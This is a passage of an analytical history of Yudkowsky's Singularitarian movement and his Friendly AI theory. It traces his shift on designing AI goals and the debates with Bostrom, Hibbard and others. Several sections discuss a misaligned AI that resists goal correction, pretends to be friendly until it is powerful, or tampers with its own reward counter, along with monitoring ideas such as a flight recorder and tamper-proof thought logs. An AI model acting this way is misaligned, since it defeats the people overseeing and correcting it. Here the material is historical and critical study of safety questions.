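The movement offered eternal life and an end to suffering, expected both within a few decades, and had a founding text made up of principles. Because of this, critics concluded that it was a religion for people who liked computers. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan cites Yudkowsky's beliefs and a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead as examples of clever people believing things he finds preposterous. Yudkowsky himself used religious language in the Plan, where he advised writers to make readers feel "the holiness of creating a new mind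 unmarred by hate".

Members knew about the charge. In September 2000, during a discussion about whether to rename the movement, John Grigg proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap and said he had no authority over anyone. He referred Grigg to the principle of Independence, under which the last Singularitarian alive would carry on without the others' permission.

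Ultratechnology was the more important reply. Yudkowsky wrote that something people get by pressing a button is technology, and something they get by chanting a spell is magic. He expected the Singularity to happen only if someone built it, and rejected the idea that it was destined to happen for moral reasons. Singularitarians could have religious motives as long as these didn't affect the engineering.

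This is a good answer to the claim that the Singularity is supernatural. A forecast isn't false because it resembles a prophecy, and a forecast that a vaccine would end a plague would resemble one too. But critics also suspected that people believed in the Singularity because they wanted to, which is possible even if its mechanism is natural. It is more useful to ask whether the believers would notice if they were wrong. Worley wrote in *Singularitarian FAQ* that members expected the Singularity by about 2030, and that if it hadn't come by then, there had probably been a disaster. If 2031 arrives with neither, that prediction will have failed. Yudkowsky also founded an institute to bring about a good outcome and soon changed his mind about what that required, which is difficult to reconcile with blind faith.

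### The charge of a eugenic ancestry

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres made a different criticism in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They treat Singularitarianism as one of seven connected movements, along with transhumanism, Extropianism, modern cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they link the goal of building human-level or greater AI, through transhumanism, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, starting with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. They want researchers to build systems with well-defined, limited purposes instead. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how general AI became a dominant goal.

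The history can help explain why certain ideas seemed natural to these writers. A movement that prizes intelligence above almost everything may be too ready to value people by how intelligent they are. The Shiva-Singularity, in which the death of humanity is a reasonable exchange for a better mind, comes close to this.

Yudkowsky traced his movement's ancestry instead through transhumanism and libertarian science fiction to science and engineering, and added that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument". He is right, because Galton's beliefs have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would cure diseases or kill everyone. The Principles also reject the idea most characteristic of eugenics, that some people deserve a future more than others. Under Globalism, a person's fate could not depend on "native intellectual talents", and any upgrade had to be open to everyone. Unlike eugenicists,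 who decided which people should have children, Yudkowsky wanted the same future for everyone, but he didn't propose asking people first whether they wanted it.

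## How Friendliness became the condition of a good outcome

When Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he wanted it to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible. By mid-2003 he was warning that a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would kill everyone. In between, he worked on what he called Friendliness, meaning goals that make a superintelligence benefit people. He treated these goals as a backup at first, but later came to believe that there could be no good outcome without them.

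Over these years he held three different views about whether anyone needs to design a machine's goals:

| View | What happens if nobody designs the goals | What builders should do | When Yudkowsky held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | An intelligent enough machine finds the right goals | Hurry | 1996 to 1999 |
| Insurance | The machine may find the right goals, or it may not | Hurry, but design some goals in case it fails | March 2000 to at least June 2002 |
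| Necessity | The machine destroys nearly everything people value | Wait until they know how to design its goals | By May 2003 (he later recalled late 2002) |

An AI's goals need to be designed whether the design is insurance or a necessity, but the difference affects how fast the project can proceed. If the designed goals are only a backup, a rough design is better than none and the project can go ahead, whereas a rough design may be fatal if everything depends on them.

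### Suggestions for a Sysop

In March 1999, Yudkowsky said he could accept Bostrom's fallback, which was that superintelligences should respect human rights if they found no objective morality. On 13 March 2000, Yudkowsky defended a fallback of his own against D. den Otter, a member of the Extropian list who preferred uploading himself to trusting an AI with his life.

The two men agreed that an AI's motives were "a coinflip". They thought it might be nice or might wipe people out, and that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. Yudkowsky still wanted to build a "Sysop", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. This superintelligence would divide resources equally and stop people from harming one another.

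He argued that den Otter would end up wanting a Sysop too. If a thousand people uploaded themselves and fought over the solar system until one was left, each would have a one in a thousand chance of winning all of it. Under a peace treaty, each would be certain to get a thousandth. The expected amount of matter is the same, but nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. If fun grew with the square root of mass, the treaty would be worth about 32 times as much as the fight. Since the uploaded minds couldn't trust one another to enforce a treaty, they would need an impartial program to do it.

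Yudkowsky wrote terms for such a treaty and called them "suggestions", for the machine to follow if it discovered no other motives. He reasoned that in that case nothing would be objectively better than the happy future he had suggested.

Yudkowsky considered two further safeguards and rejected both. One was an override for the programmers, which he thought would cause more social anxiety than it was worth. The other was a pause, in which the AI would upload everyone and give them a couple of thousand subjective millennia to enjoy themselves before it became intelligent enough to discover an objective morality, which might be unwelcome. He was willing to spend a few hours of real time on this, but he didn't think the machine would agree. While it was unsure whether pausing was right, it would conclude that it should upgrade itself a little further and find out. He thought this reasoning was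 correct, which shows how much he still expected from moral discovery. The same argument could defeat almost any restraint, since a machine can always be unsure whether a restraint is right.

### Why insure against a danger you doubt?

In September 2000, a list member called Zero Powers asked how an AI would stay friendly once it began to ask existential questions. If there was no objective morality, Yudkowsky replied, those questions had no answers, so asking them would do no harm. If there was one, "the initial suggestions will get junked anyway". His reply contains the whole insurance argument:

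| | Nobody designs the goals | Somebody designs them well |
|---|---|---|
| Objective morality exists, and the machine can find it | The machine acts on it | The machine drops its first goals and acts on it |
| There is no objective morality | The machine might do anything, or nothing | The machine does what its designers hoped |

If objective morality exists, the design of a superintelligence's goals makes no difference, but otherwise the outcome depends entirely on that design. Designing the goals is therefore never worse than leaving them out, and it may be far better.

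The argument can persuade even someone who thinks the danger is small, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. People on the list had argued since 1996 about whether superintelligences would be ethical, and neither side could prove its case. Someone who was 95 percent sure they would be could keep that view and still have a reason to prepare for the other 5 percent. The only remaining dispute was how much work the preparation was worth.

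### Goals that get in the way

The claim that the machine will abandon its original goals is the weakest part of the argument. As Bostrom had argued, a mind does not want to change its fundamental values. A machine built to make people happy might discover an objective morality that required something else and still carry on making people happy, in which case its design would have prevented the better outcome.

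Let *m* be the chance that a machine without designed goals would discover the right ones and act on them, and let *G* be the value of that outcome. Let *D* be the value of a future run on well-designed goals, and count a machine with neither kind of goal as worth 0. If *b* is the chance that designed goals block the discovery, design adds (1 − *m*)*D* and costs *mb*(*G* − *D*). It is worthwhile if

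*b* < (1 − *m*)*D* / *m*(*G* − *D*).

If the designed future is half as good as the morally best one, this simplifies to *b* < (1 − *m*)/*m*:

| Confidence that the machine would find the right goals alone | Largest acceptable risk that design blocks it |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 1 percent |
| 95 percent | 5 percent |
| 80 percent | 25 percent |
| 50 percent | Any risk |

People who trusted the machine to find morality, whom the argument was meant to persuade, therefore have the most reason to worry about blocking, while people who already doubted that the machine would find it can ignore the problem.

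Yudkowsky's solution was to have the machine treat its first goals as provisional. The programmers would admit that these goals had no ultimate justification, and the machine would keep them until it had "an actual superior alternative". It would have to preserve the goals through every rewrite if there was no moral truth, but give them up if there was one. It would also have to distinguish a real moral discovery from a persuasive error. If it gave up its goals too easily, they would offer no protection if there was no moral truth, the only case in which they were needed.

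On 14 September Yudkowsky explained why he thought such a machine was possible. He had once held only interim goals. He had since moved to what he called a split-case scenario, with one set of goals for a world with objective morality and another for a world without it, and his new goals hadn't reverted to the old ones. This is weak evidence, because it concerns one man over two years at most, and he couldn't rewrite his own brain.

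Samantha Atkins warned him in that exchange against assuming that anyone had a reasonably complete grasp of the problem. He agreed, but said he could write a full set of instructions for the Sysop immediately if he had to, though he would have to take "some dangerous shortcuts", such as relying for a time on trustworthy people.

### "Super-ethical (probably true)"

Other members noticed the change. On 8 September, xgl corrected an earlier summary of the theory because Yudkowsky's recent posts allowed that there might be no objective ethics. In November Yudkowsky admitted that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he "took objective morality as the default assumption". He said he had got over this and now described the problem strictly in terms of cause and effect.

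Yudkowsky was less certain in his April 2001 revision of the Singularitarian Principles. He recalled having been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", which he now marked "probably true", and that this would look to people like kindness and love, which he now marked "unknown". He added that things had become a bit more complicated with the invention of Friendly AI.

If there was an ultimate good, he now hoped it would include endless life and growth for everyone, but he refused to hope for this if the ultimate good forbade it. If there was no ultimate good, he would choose endless life and growth anyway. Friendliness therefore protected people only if no higher morality overruled it.

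His estimate of the odds also moved back and forth. On 5 September 2000, Yudkowsky described "the default scenario" as one in which all ultimate goals are arbitrary, so a superintelligence should do as people ask "for lack of anything better to do". Seven months later he thought it probable that superintelligences would be ethical by themselves. He may have changed his mind twice, or he may have been careless about probabilities in a quick message to a mailing list.

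*Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's book-length design of 2001, made the backup a technical subject. By May 2002 he was warning people who wanted to build such a machine against relying on comparisons with human beings or ordinary programs, which led them to expect "behaviors that are not automatic". In June he explained why he had given up an earlier plan for a machine that valued life, truth and joy. He wrote that unless there is an objective morality, people may legitimately disagree about such things, so the machine should respect what each person wants. He mentioned in passing that Friendliness could handle an objective morality too, so the insurance argument still covered both possibilities.

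In a message of 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky described a machine trained to produce happiness, as experts recognise it in people's faces, voices and movements. He thought a drug could satisfy that goal, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work for as long as it was too weak to replace people, or expected to lose if it tried. In this example, greater intelligence only makes the machine better at choosing when to replace people, whereas on the discovery view, a machine clever enough to do so would also be clever enough to see that it was wrong.

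### The story he told in 2008

Yudkowsky described this change in a series of blog posts dated September 2008 on GreaterWrong (2008). He wrote about his younger selves in the third person, with names such as "Eliezer1997".

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (19 September 2008), Yudkowsky criticised his old proof that people can ignore the possibility that life has no meaning. That possibility drops out of the calculation of which option is best because it gives every outcome the same value, and it would drop out just as well if that value were 100 instead of 0. He thought his deeper mistake was assuming that an argument able to compel every mind would be the same thing as what people mean by "right".

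Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (23 September), when it occurred to him that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Their preference didn't matter under his theory, because nothing would matter if life was meaningless. But it gave them a reason to oppose his project and support one that would respect their wishes. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably rather live. So he set out to fix what looked like a small flaw in his theory, and for the first time he had to work out how to write a morality into a machine. He thinks his reason for starting hardly mattered, and that the detailed work taught him how hard the problem was.

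The backup also made it easier for him to change his mind slowly. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (24 September), he recalled that he could admit a 10 percent chance of having been wrong, then 20 percent, without ever feeling that he had to rethink everything. He had originally been in a hurry because he assumed that any superintelligence would be good enough. He was still in a hurry after he began to doubt this, and meant to start programming as soon as there was enough money.

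In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (25 September), Yudkowsky traced the final break to a science fiction story he was trying to write, in which a physical effect forced events towards a particular outcome without a mind. He already thought of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. The story gave him a third example, and he saw that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

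The idea persuaded him because it left out everything that had made goals seem wise or foolish. A machine that predicts the result of each action and takes the one that scores highest will pursue whatever its scoring rule favours, and nothing in that process requires it to check whether the rule is good.

He then reexamined his 1997 design, which was supposed to work out what was worth doing and prepare for it in the meantime. Computers and stored energy are useful for almost any purpose, so a machine that never found a purpose would keep producing them. He concluded that it would have turned everything within reach, including people, into idle computers and unused energy.

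Yudkowsky dated this to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (30 September). He realised that being more careful than his rivals might not be enough, because nature was "allowed to kill" even the best project. He decided he had to stop and say he wasn't ready to write code.

A reader called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process, and another commenter pointed to minds with circular preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, no scoring rule fits, because tea would have to score higher than itself. Yudkowsky agreed that human beings don't maximize any such score, but thought his insight still held. That insight supports the claim that a superintelligence could have a disastrous goal, but to show that nearly every superintelligence without carefully designed goals would be disastrous, he also needed evidence about the kinds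 of minds people are likely to build.

### How far to trust it

Yudkowsky warned his readers that he couldn't bear to reread his old writing and wasn't sure he correctly remembered the order of events or even the year. One commenter thought most of it had happened about a year earlier, and remembered being intensely relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out.

Yudkowsky's messages from the time differ from his recollections. He remembered Atkins already paying for the institute when he thought of a backup, but he was defending default goals in March 2000, four months before he and Atkins founded it. He also left out Bostrom, who had suggested much the same thing a year before that. His account of his motive is more convincing. He remembered wanting to remove a reason for people to fight over his project, and the man he was arguing with in March 2000 had that reason.

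He was also harder on his younger self than the record supports. He recalled assuming before 2001 that progress towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger", but in 2000 he had called an AI's motives a coin toss and thought that it might exterminate humanity. He had actually believed that an extermination might be right. He also recalled admitting no important mistake by 2001, but in November 2000 he had apologised for being cavalier. He may not have counted the apology because it was for carelessness, and he still thought the theory was probably true.

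Yudkowsky cited abandoning open-source development as the one change of strategy that followed from his doubts. But in the note he added to *The Plan to Singularity* at the time, he gave a different reason, that the project might need fewer resources than he had thought.

Yudkowsky's final break plausibly came in late 2002, though the evidence for that date is mainly his own memory. A commenter quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said that he would welcome research on enhancing human intelligence, but that people weren't paying enough attention to support it. The message gives no sign that he had just discovered his plans would have killed everyone. The warning about mannequins came less than six months later, and the institute cancelled its programming language, Flare, in 2003, which fits a decision not to start coding. Going by the documents, the change happened between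 June 2002 and May 2003.

He also had a reason to make the story dramatic. He was writing for people who wanted to build AI and had excuses for not worrying about its goals, and his own past was a useful warning to them. The messages show a slower, less tidy change that owed more to other people's objections.

### Bostrom and Hibbard reach the same problem

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He listed ways this could happen suddenly, roughly in order of probability. He placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth, ahead of an engineered disease but behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people might unknowingly be living.

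In Bostrom's example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Its programmers had mistakenly made a subgoal its supreme goal. This closely resembles what Yudkowsky says he discovered about his own design in late 2002, after Bostrom had written the first version of his paper in 2001.

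Bostrom also explained why such a mistake would differ from most engineering errors. People usually learn from accidents, but an accident that kills everybody leaves no one to learn from it. The designers can't count on correcting the goals after seeing what the machine does, so they have to foresee the failure and prevent it.

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) kept part of the discovery view. To the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, he wrote, a superintelligence could easily do it better than people. But he thought its designers would choose its goals. It might understand morality perfectly and still turn the Earth into paperclip factories because a well-meaning team had made a mistake in those goals, or its creators might deliberately build it to serve only themselves. Even so, he didn't ask for delay. He thought a carefully built superintelligence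 could help with other dangers, including nanotechnology, so there was some reason to build it first.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 building superintelligent machines that would recognise expressions of human happiness and treat that happiness as their basic value. He was still arguing with Yudkowsky over criticism of this idea in 2006. In *SIAI critique*, Hibbard argued against the institute that values can only come from other values. If so, a machine can't reason its way to values without starting from some, and somebody has to supply the first ones. Hibbard therefore did not need an insurance argument. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to choose the goals, and the mannequins were Yudkowsky's answer to a proposal like Hibbard's.

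### Those who kept going

The case for succession that Moravec made, and that Sutton still defended in 2025, didn't depend on designing goals to protect people.

Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI called Webmind, took goals seriously but didn't share the alarm. In October 2000 Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel imagined a Friendly AI becoming more intelligent slowly, while it still worked within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that its intelligence would rise very fast, or at least that it made sense to design for that possibility. Goertzel wasn't convinced, and in 2010 he published an essay rejecting what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI would very probably destroy humanity unless its makers had first shown it to be safe.

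Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a more practical objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's last post in the series. He thought anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He also expected solving it to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful team would come second. Another commenter answered that there was no point in building AI sooner unless the outcome was good.

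Both had a point, since a team gains nothing by building a deadly machine first or by finishing a perfect theory after somebody else's machine has taken over. If the necessity view and Legg's estimate are both correct, and nobody can slow the other teams down, there is very little hope of a good outcome.

### From condition to prohibition

Yudkowsky eventually accepted that conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, he and Nate Soares argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Developers train a modern AI's network until it behaves well rather than writing goals into it, so whatever goals it acquires are a by-product. Yudkowsky and Soares compared this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar carried energy. People then invented sweeteners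 that satisfy the taste without providing energy. In the same way, a machine might behave helpfully during training and, once it had more power, pursue something its makers never intended.

Yudkowsky didn't deny that a superintelligence with the right goals would be good. He still believed, as he had by 2003, that a good outcome depended on giving it those goals. But he no longer expected anyone to manage this in time, so he wanted governments to stop attempts to build one.

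By then even Yudkowsky's critics seldom relied on the discovery view. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to him on Econlib in 2016, had agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but rejected the alarm. The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found the effective altruism movement, reviewed the book soon after it appeared and also accepted that AI might be very dangerous. But he thought that the comparison with evolution was weak, that the argument depended on an unstated assumption of a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and that the book treated any misalignment as if it were catastrophic.

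Developers, unlike evolution, can test an unfinished model repeatedly and correct what they find, an important difference that the comparison leaves out. The reply is that a model may merely learn to pass the tests, and corrections made on a weak machine may not hold in a strong one. The sudden jump therefore matters a great deal, because only gradual progress would let developers find out on weaker machines which corrections fail.

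MacAskill's point about misalignment is harder to answer. An AI that cares slightly too much about pleasing its users has the wrong goals, but it might not want to seize power, or might prefer a safe bargain with people to a risky fight. Yudkowsky can answer that a small error grows as a machine gets better at pursuing its goal, so that a machine meant to make people smile ends up making mannequins. That is a good reason to fear a machine that pursues a single goal without limit. But it doesn't show that every imperfectly trained machine will become one, which it would have to do to justify the certainty in the book's title.

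## What Creating Friendly AI asked of a machine in 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to design a machine that could find and correct mistakes in its own goals, so that a small mistake need not ruin everything. He wanted the machine to remain Friendly however intelligent it became. That ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because it might outgrow both.

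Yudkowsky planned for the worst, like an engineer who designs a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. He assumed that the AI would become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that nobody would be able to switch it off, and that its programmers would make basic philosophical errors. A Friendly AI would have to make the right decisions, be able to learn which decisions are right, and want to learn this. Yudkowsky thought that only the last requirement was peculiar to Friendly AI, because any clever machine has to learn and decide.

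### Where goals get their value

*Creating Friendly AI* defines a supergoal as something the AI values for its own sake. Every other goal is a subgoal, which has value only because the AI expects it to serve a supergoal. If a supergoal is worth 100 and clearing a road junction has an 80 percent chance of achieving it, clearing the junction is worth 80. If sending a tow truck has a 50 percent chance of clearing the junction, sending it is worth 40. When the AI learns that the truck has broken down, that value falls to zero.

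This arrangement keeps means from turning into ends. An AI that valued flowing traffic for its own sake might run over pedestrians to speed it up, because it had never considered that this was bad. A Friendly AI would want traffic to flow because people want to get somewhere, so it would have a reason to stop for pedestrians.

Every subgoal inherits any error in the supergoal. Yudkowsky proposed a provisional supergoal of preventing involuntary pain, death and coercion, and of helping people get what they ask for. Most of his design deals with what should happen if that supergoal is wrong.

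### A punch on the nose

Yudkowsky thought people often imagined dangerous machines as resentful because human minds were the only ones they had met. A man punched on the nose clenches his fists before he thinks, because natural selection favoured ancestors who hit back. A young AI would have no such reflex. It might decide to stand somewhere else next time, or ask whether the punch served some useful purpose. To think of hitting back, it would have to work out that the attacker was hostile to it in particular, and that people attack less often when they expect retaliation.

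Yudkowsky argued that an AI might learn that retaliation is sometimes useful but would still have little reason to make it an instinct. Doing so would save perhaps a millisecond, and the AI would then retaliate even when this defeated its supergoal. He made a similar argument about selfishness and rebellion. Evolution gave these traits to people, so programmers would not have to remove them from a machine.

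That is a good argument about a machine whose programmers write every part of its mind. Today's language models learn from human writing and can pick up patterns of anger and self-interest that nobody meant to include. A machine with the wrong supergoal also has a reason to stop people from changing it, even if it feels no resentment.

### Treating the goal as a guess

A programmer might tell an AI that runs a city's traffic lights how much a minute's delay matters for different people. She means to give bus passengers a weight of 1, the same as drivers, but types 0.1. A bus with 50 passengers now counts for 5, so it has to wait for six cars with one driver each.

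If the AI takes this number as correct by definition, it will resist when the programmer tries to change it. The new number would make it hold up drivers for the sake of bus passengers, which is bad according to the current number. Yudkowsky's remedy, which he called external reference semantics, was to have the AI treat its stated goal as a guess about something outside itself. What the programmer types is then evidence of what the goal should be. When she says she meant 1, she gives the AI better evidence, so it has a reason to accept the correction.

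The AI also has a reason to ask. Creating Friendly AI gives an example in which an AI has a 50 percent chance of choosing correctly by itself and 90 percent if it asks. If the wrong weight wastes 1,000 hours of the city's time a day, asking saves 400 hours a day on average.

Yudkowsky also calculated how much one objection should count. The AI starts out 90 percent sure that an action is Friendly. Its programmer objects to 90 percent of unFriendly actions and mistakenly objects to only one Friendly action in 10,000. After an objection, the AI should be 99.9 percent sure that the action is wrong. The same formula gives very different answers if the AI is more confident at the start:

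| AI's confidence that the action is Friendly | Chance that it is wrong, after an objection |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 47 percent |
| 99.999 percent | 8 percent |

In the last row, the AI concludes that the programmer has probably made a mistake, and it may go ahead. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But a wrongly confident machine is the one that most needs correction, and uncertainty about its goal no longer leads it to accept correction.

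Yudkowsky illustrated other failures with four imaginary conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The first AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer and refuses to reconsider, since reconsidering would mean fewer copies. The second aims to satisfy him and offers to rewire his brain until he is satisfied. The third gladly accepts correction and understands that it should do what he would sanely want, but it is still dangerous because it acts before he can correct it, and it has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking. Only the fourth, which has practised on similar cases, takes a few extra seconds to ask him first.

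### Finding the reasons behind a judgement

Asking the programmer helps if she mistyped the number, but not if she chose it because of a mistaken belief. Suppose she meant 0.1 because she believes that most bus passengers are retired and in no hurry. If the AI asks, she will confirm the number.

In Yudkowsky's second mechanism, shaper/anchor semantics, the AI looks for what led her to that judgement. A shaper is anything that influences a person's moral conclusions, such as a principle or a factual belief. Here the AI finds the principle that a delay matters more when it disrupts someone's plans, and the belief that bus passengers have few plans to disrupt. It then learns from ticket records that most of them are going to work. The AI keeps the principle, corrects the belief, and arrives at a weight of about 1.

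People often can't give all their reasons. The programmer might insist that the lights must never leave a pedestrian stranded in the middle of the road, and cite an accident statistic that turns out to be false. Her judgement then serves as an anchor. The AI keeps the rule despite the false statistic, assumes that there may be a good reason she hasn't put into words, and looks for it.

The AI must also decide which of a person's reasons to keep. Yudkowsky wanted it to judge each part of someone's morality by the rest. For example, most people think it is wrong to invent excuses for what they already want to do, so the AI could discard conclusions they reached that way. This works for the mistake about buses, which the programmer would give up if she saw the records, but it works less well for a prejudice that fits her other beliefs. An AI that can explain away her mistakes might also explain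 away a correct objection. Yudkowsky admitted that this kind of reasoning requires high intelligence, and that an AI might become capable of explosive self-improvement before it could reason this way usefully.

### Errors in the machine's own design

The mistake could also be in the program that looks for people's reasons. Perhaps the programmer accidentally made it read only the letters that drivers send to the city. However carefully the AI uses this program, it will keep concluding that buses should wait.

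Under causal validity semantics, the third mechanism, the AI treats a line of code only as evidence that a person once thought it should have that line. The AI works out how it came to exist, from its makers' intentions to their keystrokes, and looks for anything that interfered on the way. Yudkowsky compared this to typing. Someone typing "friendly" who finds a q after the r will correct it, unless they have some reason to prefer "frqendly". The programmer wanted to find everybody's reasons, so the AI treats the bias towards drivers as a similar mistake and rewrites the program. It could even replace causal validity semantics if its makers came to regret using it.

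One mechanism in *Creating Friendly AI* relies on the rule that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. The rule lets the AI discount anything that came from a bug or a lie. But the AI's makers have causes too, which go back through natural selection to chemicals with no purposes. If the AI applied the rule consistently, nothing would be valid, including the programmer's good intentions. Yudkowsky replied that the rule would then also invalidate the reason for applying it, though he admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part". He settled for having the AI use its whole philosophy to judge each part of itself. A mostly decent mind might improve this way, but a mind with cruel principles that supported each other could approve of them.

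### A machine that could rewrite its own score

An AI that can change its own code can also change the part that measures its success. Something similar had already happened in EURISKO, where one rule earned almost the highest possible rating by listing itself as a discoverer of every promising idea. Lenat solved the problem by adding a small section of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

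Yudkowsky accepted such a ban for a young AI, but he didn't think it could last in one that redesigns itself. A mature AI would have to reject the change for its own reasons. For example, the traffic AI might be able to set its count of the minutes people lose to zero, but it would predict that the buses would still be stuck. Because it would judge that future by its current goal, which is for people to arrive, it would see it as a failure, even if its altered self would be pleased.

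An AI's behavior depends on how it represents its goal. If the goal is to satisfy whatever its memory contains under the heading "Friendliness", the AI can succeed by putting something easy there. If the goal is only the present description, the AI won't make that substitution, but it will also reject the programmers' corrections. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to aim at what the description refers to. That may be hard to arrange, because a machine trained with high scores as rewards might come to pursue the scores themselves, and its goal would then give it no reason not to alter the counter that records them.

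### Docility by design

Good and Yudkowsky both wanted a machine that would help people correct it. Good never explained how to make a machine docile, but Yudkowsky tried to design a reason for it to help. An AI that is unsure of its goal, and believes its programmers understand that goal better, has a reason to help them find its mistakes. Its designers would therefore depend less on the strict rules that Vinge expected to handicap a machine.

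Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would agree to safeguards against itself. If its programmers showed it another new and untested AI, it would advise them to take precautions. With no pride to protect, it should give the same advice about itself after reading its own code. It could help them build a readable record of its thoughts that it couldn't tamper with, which would show any decision to deceive them.

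The builders would still need to know whether they had succeeded. Yudkowsky expected an AI that had gone wrong to pretend to be Friendly until it was superintelligent. He proposed a "flight recorder" that would save every input, so that people could reconstruct the AI's mind at any past moment. A deceptive AI would then have to hide its thoughts even from tools invented later. But fully checking a three-year-old AI could take another three years, and he didn't expect the institute to be able to afford a flight recorder at first. A record of the AI's readable thoughts would be cheaper, but it would work only if the plan to deceive appeared in it before the deception began.

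### How much the machine would repair

Yudkowsky hoped people would look back and say they had won "cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin". The programmers had to build an AI that wanted to be Friendly, distrusted circular reasoning and was willing to examine itself. If they got this core right, the AI could correct any number of errors in its stated goals, its code and its makers' philosophy. He thought different teams that got the core right would ideally end up with the same AI, and that even a teacher who relied on gut instinct might succeed.

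The AI would base its final idea of Friendliness on what nearly all human beings share, and ignore personal opinions, so that the result wouldn't depend on who programmed it. Yudkowsky thought that selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each person wants a different person to benefit, while concern for others would add up. He gave the example of two children with a candy bar. The boy wants all of it and the girl wants to split it equally. The fair answer is half each, not three-quarters for him as a compromise. But unkind wishes that most people share would add up too, such as wanting wrongdoers to suffer and putting human interests far above those of other animals.

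He concluded that an AI of this kind, with enough Friendliness content, could correctly handle any moral problem that a human could. He called this conclusion "very tentative" because he had reached it only recently. The conclusion preserved part of his earlier hope that a superintelligence would discover what is right. People would now give the machine a decent beginning instead of leaving it to start from nothing, but it would still do most of the remaining work.

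This makes sense for errors that leave the AI willing and able to correct itself. If the core is wrong, the part that should make the repairs is broken. By Yudkowsky's own assumptions, the programmers might have only hours to notice the error and would not get a second attempt.

### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard's rival proposal of 2001, to make human happiness a machine's basic value, was simpler. He thought that an AI's values should make it safe and that its learning and reasoning only had to be accurate, whereas Yudkowsky also wanted to shape how an AI thinks about itself. Hibbard wanted the people who taught young AIs to be screened like those who control major weapons.

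In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected first to the institute's neglect of politics. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing billions of dollars. Corporations would own these AIs and direct them to make profits, while governments would want political and military power. He therefore called for a public movement to demand regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

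He also complained that the guidelines did not precisely define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a rich organisation could define them to suit itself. Only a superintelligence could find out what nearly all humans share, and until the AI became one, it would learn from whatever values its programmers chose. This exposes a gap in causal validity semantics, because if a company deliberately builds an AI to make the company rich, the code matches the intention and the AI has no error to find.

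Yudkowsky replied the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a set of values could give it values that were fair to everyone, while anyone who didn't would lose control of it, whoever it was supposed to serve. He was much more afraid that people would destroy the world by accident.

Yudkowsky conceded that the definitions were missing and called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". A finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, information from the AI's senses, and computations the AI knew how to perform. He now considered a working design "very hard" to find. He also said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

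On politics, Yudkowsky relied on the good intentions of AI's builders. He found it hard to believe that anyone capable of building a Friendly AI would use it for something "small and mean". But technical skill doesn't make people generous, and the builders' employers may decide how the AI is used. A few very large companies now own the most capable AI systems, much as Hibbard expected. Yudkowsky has since come to want government action himself, though he wants a ban, which doesn't require officials to recognise a safe design.

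Ben Goertzel thought the most important disagreement was about speed. If AI improves gradually, officials have time to learn what to regulate. If one machine becomes superintelligent within hours, as Yudkowsky expected, an agency could easily be too late.

Yudkowsky continued the argument about happiness in a 2006 book chapter, three years after he had raised the mannequins, using Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that he had proposed reinforcement learning, a general way of separating a machine's motives from the means it uses, and that Yudkowsky had confused it with one kind of neural network. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was general, and that Hibbard could always name another algorithm without explaining how it would avoid the problem. Hibbard was right about the meaning of reinforcement learning, but a better learning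 method doesn't help if the mannequins meet every criterion for happiness that the machine has learned.

### What became of the design

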